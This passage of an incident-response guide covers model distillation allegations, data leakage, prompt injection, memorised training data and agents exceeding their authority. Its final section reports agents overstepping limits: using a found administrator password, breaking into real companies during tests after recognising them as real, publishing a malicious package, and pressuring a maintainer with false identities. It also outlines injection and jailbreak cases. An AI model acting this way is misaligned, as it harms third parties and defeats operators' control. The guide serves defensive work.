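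Google's evidence for the smaller case is weaker. Its analysts inferred that someone was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in other languages because the questions were wide-ranging and Gemini was instructed to reason in the user's language. A researcher testing Gemini's multilingual abilities might send similar requests. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero".

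The accused companies have said little. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Reuters when OpenAI complained to Congress about it in February, The News reports. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered an earlier accusation in June. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes an expert who called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named among seven laboratories that it said had distilled Claude, so he isn't neutral either.

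China's commerce ministry responded more forcefully, calling the US allegations groundless, describing distillation as common practice and threatening countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the ministry also claimed the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

### Government action and independent evidence

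According to TechRadar, the White House accused China of industrial-scale copying in a memo on 23 April, and the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry China's laboratories.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

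The advisory adds official support, but at least one passage is puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself gives R1's release as early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the discrepancy is still a good reason to want the underlying records.

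A little evidence comes from elsewhere, though its source, Microsoft, is a major investor in OpenAI. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024, well before the 2026 disclosures.

Somebody very likely distilled American models on a large scale, since three competing companies reported it. The case against particular laboratories is plausible but rests mostly on private logs. It is much less clear how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges a laboratory collected also doesn't show how much its model improved.

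### Telling a distiller from a good customer

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use without human variation, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic adds repetitive prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the checks below are suggested ways to rule it out.

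| Sign | Innocent user who shows it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts with shared payment methods or matching timing | A company with many staff accounts | Whether one identifiable company acknowledges them all |
| Systematic coverage of one skill | An evaluator running a benchmark | Whether the requests stop when the list of questions ends |
| Steady automated volume | A business with an assistant on its website | Whether traffic rises and falls with its customers' day |
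| Repeated requests for hidden reasoning | A researcher studying how models reason | Whether a known institution confirms the project |

The furniture retailer would set off some of these alarms because its assistant runs day and night, sends the same standing instructions with every request and covers one narrow subject. But the retailer uses an account in its own name, its traffic falls when shoppers are asleep, and it has no interest in how the model reasons.

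Evaluators are harder to distinguish from people copying a model's behaviour. Someone who asks a model 5,000 questions 30 times each, to average out the randomness in its answers, generates 150,000 exchanges, about the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The provider can't tell the two apart by volume, so it has to find out who the user is.

Limits on individual accounts don't help much. Anthropic's February totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The pattern is visible only across many accounts, and some of those may belong to innocent people. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

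A suspicious account may also belong to a victim. Infosecurity Magazine describes a gang that steals logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. If the retailer's login were used in a distillation campaign, the retailer would need to know quickly, since the thief might be able to use the login for other things. So the provider should suspend the login and contact the account's owner using contact details it held before the suspicious activity began.

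CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's filters may wrongly block up to 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a retailer sending a million requests a month, that could leave up to 1,000 of its customers without an answer. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where the error rate is below 0.1%, so honest customers may pay for some requests that were blocked by mistake.

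The agencies' advice on countermeasures is riskier. Help Net Security reports that providers may give a suspected distiller less detailed answers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. This is reasonable once the provider has confirmed who is behind the account. But if the suspect is a safety evaluator, they may publish results for the wrong model. On suspicion alone, a provider should use only measures the customer can see, such as an identity check or slower service. Secretly giving paying customers worse answers is serious enough that the board should approve the policy in advance.

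### Who should hear first

Suspected weight theft is already an automatic trigger because delay can do so much harm. During a 19-minute transfer, the on-call engineer can still cut the connection, and a thief with half the file probably can't run the model. A thief who gets the whole file can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The company must then decide whether to warn governments that an unprotected copy is outside its control, and the time limit for reporting the incident may already have started.

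A day's delay matters much less with distillation. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba collected almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, about 2% of the campaign's total. The security team can ban accounts without asking anyone, and Anthropic says it has often done so within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK. Google also describes extraction attempts as frequent, so most cases can wait for the board's regular report.

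Bans don't always work, however. Chen and Zhang note that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter Reuters reported on 25 June, but the exchanges Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba continued into July. If both concern the same campaign, the traffic continued after Anthropic had identified its source. A sensible rule would be to tell the board about any campaign still running a week after the first bans. By then the remaining options may include closing a sales channel or suing a foreign company, which the security team can't decide to do alone.

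### When the copied skill is dangerous

Distilling a dangerous skill from millions of a model's answers is arguably as serious as stealing the model's weights, because the public faces much the same danger either way. Anthropic expects a distilled model to lose the original's safeguards. If the distilled model's developer then publishes its weights, anyone can download them, and the release can't be undone.

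Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, a model with openly published weights. CNN Chile reports that CAISSI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass.

The example is inconclusive because nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation, and the accusation comes from Anthropic, a competitor. A provider can also protect its most dangerous skills from being copied, using safeguards that don't help once a thief has the weights. Zhipu reportedly tried Claude Fable 5 first, but switched to an older Claude model and another company's model when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

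Even so, the argument is right about a narrow class of cases. If a suspected campaign concentrates on breaking into computers or on biological or chemical weapons, the board should hear about it at once, even if the security team has already banned the accounts. The board may need to decide whether to restrict the model for everyone or warn a competitor whose model the distillers will probably try next. The provider can see the subject of the requests on the first day, but may not know what the distillers' model can do until somebody releases it.

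## Telling data leakage, prompt injection and model extraction apart

Responders often don't know at first whether an incident involves model extraction. When a stranger's address appears in a customer's chat, a privacy lawyer may call it data leakage while a security engineer suspects prompt injection. Both can be right, because data leakage is an effect (information has reached someone who isn't entitled to it), prompt injection is a method, and model extraction is an aim.

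One incident can involve data leakage, prompt injection and model extraction. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report, and a laboratory's coding agent reads it and uploads the weights of an unreleased model to the attacker's server. The attacker has used prompt injection to extract a model, and the weights have leaked. In a less extreme case, researchers at the security firm Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT that could let an attacker use prompt injection to send out private conversations, hidden in lookups of website addresses, without the user noticing. OpenAI patched the flaw on 20 February 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

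The Coalition for Secure AI lists leakage under data incidents, extraction under model incidents and injection under deployment incidents. This works for a catalogue, but an incident form with room for only one label would force staff to choose one category. *Responding to AI Incidents*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the category can determine who responds, which escalation path they follow and which legal duties apply. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lets responders pick more than one type, then has them set severity by impact and choose containment by type.

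Responders should use an incident's effect to decide how high to escalate it, and its cause to decide how to contain it. The effect has to include what could still happen, so when an agent has carried out an injected instruction with high privileges, the incident goes to the board before anyone has found a loss.

### How data leaks

**Permission faults.** Many assistants search a company's documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the model's context. The software has to check that the user may open each document before adding its text, because the model can't be relied on to withhold text in its context.

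In January 2026 this kind of check failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its chat feature summarised emails from users' Sent and Draft folders despite "confidential" labels that should have prevented this. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates the discovery to 21 January, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says Microsoft blamed faulty code and began rolling out a fix in early February. Microsoft also said nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the bug broke a rule but didn't leak data, and most companies could handle it below board level, though a law firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from its letters might reasonably escalate it to the board.

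A flaw in Meta AI is a clearer example. Meta's servers gave each prompt and its answer a number. Sandeep Hodkasia, a security researcher, found that he could change the number to get another user's prompt and answer. Bouman's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* reports that Hodkasia told Meta about the flaw on 26 December 2024, that Meta fixed it on 24 January 2025, and that there was no evidence anyone had abused it. The first step against a permission fault is to disconnect the data source, since every user may be able to reach it.

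The same product can leak data for different reasons. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data with one click from the victim. A customer who found confidential text in the wrong place would need to know whether this kind of flaw was responsible, because only then would they need to search for an attacker.

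**Mixed sessions.** A bug in ordinary software can show one user's conversation to another. In March 2023, ChatGPT users found strangers' chats in their sidebars and OpenAI took the service offline, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT переплутав користувачів і видавав їм чужі діалоги*. Taking the whole service down was sensible because blocking one user or document doesn't help when the software is showing chats to the wrong people.

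Employees also paste confidential company data into outside AI services. ITPro cites a report by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers use AI secretly at work. The employer then relies on a company it may never have heard of to store that data securely.

In early August 2026, Cybernews researchers found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that sells access to many companies' models. It held 17.6 million files, including corporate documents and more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* says the service closed the storage a month later, and that nobody knows whether others had copied the files. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed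 in app data leak* describes a similar mistake at the app Chat & Ask AI, which let a researcher reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

The employer's own AI logs would contain no trace of leaks like these. The employer can ask the service to delete the data, but it should assume that someone has copied any password an employee pasted in, and change that password.

**Publicly indexed chats.** Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. In late July 2026, shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's results, some reportedly containing home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic replied that nobody can guess the links and that search engines find them only after users post them somewhere public (Axios, 2026, *Users' Claude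 creations are showing up in Google search*). DeepSeek users had the same problem that month. *Переписки с DeepSeek оказались в открытом доступе. Как пользователям обезопасить себя* (Российская газета, 2026) found no confirmation of a break-in, and the users had created the links themselves.

Observers disagree about what Anthropic got wrong. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask search engines not to open a page, or a "noindex" instruction on the page to ask them not to list it. РБК-Украина's *Частные чаты Claude слили в Google*, relaying a Wired report, says Anthropic used the file but left out the instruction. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found the instruction on 27 July, but Google couldn't read it because robots.txt told Google not to open the page. Either way, a search engine can list a page it has never opened if other websites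 link to it. A company whose staff share chats should have them withdraw the links before it asks search engines to remove the results.

**Uploads by the system itself.** An AI system with a search or upload tool can leak data without an attacker or a careless employee. In September 2025, some website owners noticed whole ChatGPT prompts, often about personal or work problems, in a Google tool that lists the searches leading people to their sites. *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console* (Jacobs) reports that two analysts concluded ChatGPT had been passing users' prompts to Google as search queries. OpenAI said a routing glitch had briefly affected a small number of searches. This was a software bug, but an agent that chooses to upload a private file to a public website causes the same kind of leak. In both cases, responders should turn off the tool that sends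 data out.

### Memorised training data

A model can also repeat a person's private details from its training data when its context contains nothing about them. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) traces the evidence back to 2021, when researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses just by sending it prompts. How often this happens is disputed.

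*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes a test of GPT-J, an open model. Researchers gave it the text that came just before an email address in its training data, and it produced the correct address 16% of the time on average. For phone numbers, the figure was 4%.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such tests exaggerate memorisation because the prompt often gives the answer away. They measure this with an overlap score:

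overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share / length of the answer.

Suppose the prompt contains a company's fax number, 01632 960146, and the model correctly gives the phone number as 01632 960147. The first ten of the eleven digits match, so the overlap is 10 / 11, or 0.91. The model may have just changed the last digit of the fax number.

Luo and colleagues tested three models with up to 13 billion weights, in 32 languages. The largest completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell to nearly zero. The models could also produce the addresses of people who weren't in the training data, which they can't have memorised. When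 the researchers just asked for a list of addresses or phone numbers, only 0.23% to 0.77% of the results were real. They repeated the test with the model and dataset from earlier work and reached the same conclusion.

The study is persuasive about those models, but they are small by current standards, and it didn't cover later training. It therefore offers little reassurance to a retailer whose provider has trained a model further on old customer chats.

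Commercial models can memorise long texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. In the best runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak first. Most experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The tests date from August and September 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

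The two studies are compatible because models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and there are far more copies of a famous novel than of one customer's phone number. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain a single leaked customer record, unless someone trained the model on the company's own records.

If that happened, the company can switch to a model trained without the records or filter the current model's answers. Filtering is the weaker remedy. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* cites an experiment in which a filter blocked every exact copy of the training data, but researchers still got the information out by asking for it in a slightly different style.

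### Checking whether the data is real

A model can invent customer data, so responders have to check whether apparently leaked data is real. They should start by searching the company's records for the exact details in the model's answer.

A match on one detail is weak evidence of data leakage. UK mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, which allows a billion combinations. If the retailer has a million customers, a randomly invented number has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to one of them. An assistant that invents 10,000 numbers will match about ten real customers by chance. But if a name, a street address and an order number all match the same record, chance is not a plausible explanation.

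Long passages are also strong evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that an exact match of about 38 words is extraordinarily unlikely unless the model has memorised the text, and they required at least 100 words before claiming extraction. In a company's incident, the passage may instead have been in the model's context. The log of retrieved documents should show whether it was.

Next, an engineer can ask the model the customer's question in a new session with document search, memory and tools switched off. If the private details appear again and the question doesn't reveal them, the model has probably memorised them. If they don't appear, the engineer needs to repeat the test enough times to rule out chance, as with any harmful output.

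In 2023, some ChatGPT users saw strangers' chats in their sidebars and wondered whether ChatGPT had made them up. 24 Канал thought it odd that invented chats would be in other languages. Their appearance in the sidebar was a better clue that they were real, because the sidebar lists stored conversations, and a model's answer doesn't normally add other people's conversations to it.

Apparent leaks of system prompts need the same check. Someone who asks a chatbot for its secret instructions may receive the real ones or a convincing imitation. The Isle of Man centre recommends logging which version of the system prompt was in use, so that staff can compare a screenshot of the reply with the right text.

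OWASP lists system prompt leakage as a separate risk from the disclosure of sensitive information. How serious a leak is depends on what the prompt contains. If the retailer's prompt only tells the assistant to be polite and discuss only furniture, the security team can deal with the leak in the ordinary way, though it may need to change some rules that an attacker can now see and work around. If the prompt contains a database password, staff should replace the password immediately and tell the board, because the trigger for sensitive data covers any quantity of passwords.

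### Questions for the first hour

The Isle of Man centre and the Coalition for Secure AI both list questions for investigators. A workable order for the first hour, drawn from their lists, is:

1. What information left, and is it real?
2. Who received it?
3. What text was in the model's context?
4. Which tools ran, and on whose login?
5. Does the behaviour of the account form a pattern?

Staff should ask the first two questions first because the answers decide how high to escalate. An honest customer who reports seeing a stranger's address can delete it, but nobody can recover an address that has reached a search engine or an unknown server. Staff should also look for other sessions with the same fault, since other customers may be affected. If staff still can't say who is affected after an hour, they should tell the board for that reason alone.

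The third question eliminates the most causes. If the stranger's record isn't in the context (including anything the assistant has stored about the user), either the model has memorised or invented it, or the software has displayed somebody else's answer. If the record is there, staff can trace how it got in. They should also check whether anyone has recently widened a permission or added a data source, because a recent change is often the quickest explanation.

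Staff then check the tool log for anything the assistant did that the customer hadn't asked for. They check the account's pattern last because they may need weeks of records from many accounts to see it. But if someone may be stealing weights, the on-call engineer should cut the connection before asking any of these questions.

### What each log field can show

The table uses seven of the fields that the Coalition for Secure AI says an AI system's log should contain. The signs are a synthesis based partly on OWASP's indicators. The first column of signs covers leaks that happen without an attacker.

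| Log field | Leak through a fault | Prompt injection | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | A user who has no right to the record | Often an innocent user, who triggers the attack | Linked accounts, or one account with very heavy use |
| prompt_text | An ordinary question | Commands if direct, an ordinary question if indirect | Many systematic variations on one kind of question |
| completion_text | Another person's real details | Data nobody asked for, or an unexpected link | Long answers that set out the model's reasoning |
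| retrieved_docs | A document the user may not open | A document that contains commands | Usually nothing unusual |
| tool_calls | Only calls that the question required | A call the user had no reason to want | Few calls if the attacker only wants answers |
| token_usage (amount of text processed) | Normal | Usually normal | High and steady |
| trace_id/session_id | Two users' data in one session | A path from the document to the tool call | The same pattern across many sessions |

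No single row is enough to identify the type of incident. A team that searches only the prompts for commands will miss an indirect injection. The team also needs the text of each retrieved document as it was when retrieved, not just a link, because an attacker can edit a web page after the attack.

The Isle of Man centre suggests that companies worried about privacy could store a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text. Comparing hashes can confirm that two texts are identical, but an investigator cannot read a malicious command in a hash. The centre's other suggestion, to keep the text and mask personal details, is much more useful for an investigation.

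The coalition's fields don't record whether the software allowed or refused access to each document. The Isle of Man centre wants companies to log this, and checking this record is often the quickest way to confirm a permission fault. The fields also don't cover the theft of weight files, so staff need the storage and network logs for that.

Sometimes every field looks normal because the fault lies outside the AI system. In October 2026 researchers found that opening a shared ChatGPT link could run an attacker's code in the reader's browser and send the reader's private chats to the attacker. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* reports that the researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts and told OpenAI on 18 October, and that OpenAI fixed it on 26 October. The attack used a weakness in software for displaying mathematics and didn't need to manipulate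 the model, but a customer might well report this as the AI leaking their chats.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a customer's record appears in a stranger's chat with the furniture retailer's assistant, and staff have confirmed that the record is real. In this version of the example, the provider has also trained the model further on the retailer's old chats, so someone trying to copy the model could also expose a customer's details.

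In this example with invented figures, staff think before looking at the logs that there is a 60% chance of a permission fault, a 30% chance of prompt injection and a 10% chance of attempted extraction. They then find that a document the assistant retrieved contains commands. To update their estimates, they ask how likely this finding would be under each explanation, multiply that likelihood by the explanation's starting probability, and divide each result by the sum of all three.

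| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of finding commands if it is true | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission fault | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Prompt injection | 30% | 0.8 | 0.240 | 94% |
| Extraction | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1% |

The products add up to 0.254, so the probability of injection is 0.240 / 0.254, or about 94%. Injection was half as likely as a permission fault at the start and is now 20 times as likely.

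The result depends heavily on the 0.02, the chance of finding commands in the documents when they had nothing to do with the leak. If attackers have filled the retailer's reviews with commands, a fifth of all sessions might retrieve one. Replacing 0.02 with 0.2 lowers the probability of injection to 63%. Staff can estimate the right value by checking a sample of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

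They also have to read the commands. Suppose the document only tells the assistant to praise a particular bookcase. An attacker trying to obtain a customer's record would be unlikely to write that. If the chance of finding such an irrelevant command is 2% when injection caused the leak and 90% when something else did, the probability of injection falls from 94% to 28%. A permission fault is again the most likely explanation, at 62%.

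None of this should delay escalation. The assistant can issue refunds, so an injection that has worked once could cost the retailer money. By the earlier calculation, a 20% suspicion was enough to justify telling the board, even about an event staff had contained. Here the suspicion was 30% before anyone opened the logs.

The 94% figure changes how staff should contain the incident. They should remove the document from the assistant's search index, look for other sessions that retrieved it, and suspend the refund tool. They should also keep order lookups switched off until someone has tested whether one customer's login can open another customer's order. That test takes a few minutes and resolves most of the remaining doubt.

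### Copying evidence before repairs

Some steps that contain an incident also destroy evidence. An assistant may keep notes about a user between conversations, and an attacker can plant an instruction in them. The Coalition for Secure AI lists resetting this memory and purging the conversation history as ways to contain an incident. Both also delete the planted instruction, which is the best evidence of when the attack began and whether other users' notes contain the same text.

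Rolling back a model causes a similar problem. If the older version behaves well, something in the newer one was probably at fault, but staff can't investigate it unless they kept a copy. The coalition therefore recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the model's weights and the vector database, which stores documents so that software can search them by meaning. It also wants companies to keep the raw outputs.

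Following "copies before containment" literally could leave an attacker active while someone copies a large database. The Isle of Man centre puts stopping the harm first and prefers containment that staff can reverse. The two approaches are compatible if staff begin with steps that delete nothing. Within minutes, they can suspend the tools, revoke the agent's login and disconnect the data source. They then copy the logs, the memory, the retrieved documents, the search index and the system prompt before they reset, delete or roll back anything.

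A deployer that rents its model can't copy the weights, so it should record the exact model name and version. It should also ask the provider on the first day to keep its own logs past their scheduled deletion. Copies kept as evidence will contain the leaked data too, so access to them should be at least as restricted as it is for the original records.

### When the cause stays unknown

Sometimes nobody finds the cause of an incident. Mayer Brown lists several reasons: faults are hard to reproduce when a model's answers vary, engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, outside vendors hold much of the evidence, and malicious activity can look like an unexpected malfunction.

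In May 2026 DeepSeek users reported that a certain command made the chatbot return fragments of what seemed to be its reasoning about other people's questions, some with personal data. vc.ru's *Пользователи DeepSeek рассказали о баге, из-за которого чат-бот присылает фрагменты из переписок* says its editor couldn't reproduce the fault and DeepSeek hadn't officially commented. DeepSeek may have fixed a bug that mixed users' sessions, or the model may have invented the fragments. Outsiders can't tell which, but DeepSeek could presumably have checked by searching its logs for the text.

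Staff should not lower the severity level because the cause is unknown. If real data reached a stranger, the effect is the same whatever the cause, and the company is less sure that it won't happen again. Staff should take containment steps for every cause that remains plausible, even if that means switching off more than they would for a known fault. The retailer could remove the assistant's access to customer records but let it keep answering questions about delivery times and sofa fabrics.

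The retailer could also add a few fictitious customers to its order database, with names and addresses that appear nowhere else. If one of them turns up in a chat, staff know the system is leaking stored records, and no real person has lost any privacy.

The business will eventually want to restore order lookups. By the 3 / *n* rule, 3,000 clean test sessions still allow for a fault in one session in 1,000, which could mean several leaks a day for a busy shop. If the incident set off an automatic trigger, the board has to approve the restart. The responsible executive should tell the board that nobody has found the cause, what the tests can and can't rule out, and which powers the assistant would regain. The board may reasonably allow lookups only for customers who have just logged in again, with ordinary software checking each order number against the account before anything reaches the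 model.

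## Agent actions outside authorised boundaries

Suppose the furniture retailer has a second agent that corrects its stock figures overnight. One night the stock database rejects the agent's login. The agent searches the server, finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, logs in with it and corrects the figures. No attacker was involved and the figures are right, but the password also gives access to the payroll, and nobody at the retailer would have let an agent use that password.

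### The three parts of the boundary

An agent's authorised boundary has three parts. Its instructions are what the operator (the company or person running the agent) has told it to do and not to do. Its technical permissions are what its logins, network and software let it do. The operator's evident intention is what a competent person who knew the facts would understand the operator to want.

The three usually agree. In the cases below they don't.

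| Case | Instructions | Technical permissions | Evident intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses an administrator's password it found | Silent | Allow it | Forbids it |
| An agent changes a live database during a freeze on changes | Forbid it | Allow it | Forbids it |
| An agent with a £50 refund limit makes an £80 refund as two of £40 | Allow it | Allow each half | Unclear |
| An agent told to break into a simulated company breaks into a real one | Allow it, as worded | Allow it | Forbids it |

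The safest rule is to treat an action as authorised only if all three parts allow it. Permissions alone are a poor guide because a company can't avoid giving agents powers that have more than one use. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order.

The split refund is harder to judge. The manager who asked for it may have forgotten the limit, or the limit may exist so that a person checks every large refund. The agent should ask. If it instead splits the refund to avoid the limit, it has crossed the boundary even if the manager later approves.

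In the last case the agent may have been unable to tell that the company was real. That affects what to repair, but not whether to escalate, because the operator didn't want a real company attacked and the victim's losses are the same either way.

The "evident intention" criterion could let operators decide after the fact whether an action was authorised, based on whether they like the result. The operator can limit this by writing down each agent's intended scope before it starts, as the US agencies recommend. For anything the document doesn't cover, a reasonable test is whether a competent new employee with the same task would have asked first.

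Tighter permissions also help, as they do against prompt injection. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck favours building authorisation into the infrastructure. But software can't easily check why an agent is using a login, so some cases will always depend on the agent's intention.

### The US definition of a control incident

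Existing definitions of a security incident assume that somebody has attacked a system. Anthropic and Microsoft objected in filings to NIST that these definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a US think tank. NIST has since proposed two categories, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST may divide its main incident guidance the same way, according to MeriTalk.

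The "SI control incident" in the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 is narrower. According to National Law Review, it occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The definition of an incident fits the three-part boundary well. Explicit policies are the instructions, while controls and security measures set the technical permissions, and implicit policies are close to evident intention. The agencies' examples extend beyond computer security to moving machinery in unauthorised ways and making payments.

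Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA reports a threshold for "significant". A company could measure significance by the damage done or by the importance of the limit the agent broke. One of OpenAI's models uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so it could cite the file in an answer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. If the file was harmless, the upload did almost no damage, but the model still published company data, and the next file might contain customer records.

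Judging by the limit is therefore better, but staff also need a way to exclude minor breaches, such as an agent writing 250 words when told to write 200. They can ask whether the same behaviour would be serious in an agent with more valuable data or broader powers. The upload would be, unlike the extra 50 words.

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose an operator tells an agent to break into a machine in a simulation, and the agent breaks into a real company. That action was probably uninstructed, because the definition covers breaches of implicit policies and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. The operator's lawyers might still argue that it was instructed, since the operator did order an attack.

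Agents can also take instructions from themselves or from each other. If an agent writes itself a note to ignore a rule and later follows the note, the action is uninstructed, because neither the operator nor an attacker gave the instruction. If an agent follows another agent's suggestion, whether the action is uninstructed depends on whether the agent that made the suggestion counts as an adversary. Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, it makes sense to treat them as a group and ask whether anyone outside the group directed them.

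In mixed cases, it may be unclear whether the agent's action was instructed. An attacker's hidden text might ask for a customer's address, and when the database denies access, the agent might use a password it found, which the attacker never asked it to do. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports a broader objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. He argues that the agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident, but investigators have the login, its permissions and a record of what the agent did. This is another reason to escalate on the action alone and leave the question of whether it was uninstructed to the final report.

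### An attacker or a bad test environment

Agents act outside their authorised boundaries for four main reasons: an attacker's instruction, a misconfigured environment, over-persistence in the task, and concealment from the operator. An attacker's instruction caused the theft from the cryptocurrency wallet on X, in which a stranger told the agents to send the money and they did.

Anthropic's tests show that a misconfigured environment can cause much the same damage without an attacker. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three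 incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the machines were in fact connected to the internet. The three models behaved differently:

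- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it took logins and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose logins the model then used to get further in.
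- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misconfiguration explains how the models got out, and the false prompt explains why they initially treated real companies as targets, but neither explains why Opus 4.7 continued after its own reasoning had identified the system as real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.

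A test by the UK's AI Security Institute further weakens the operational explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Eurasia Review reports that agents did so in 10 of the institute's 122 runs, or 8%. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute had switched off some safeguards, so the 8% rate is weak evidence about ordinary products.

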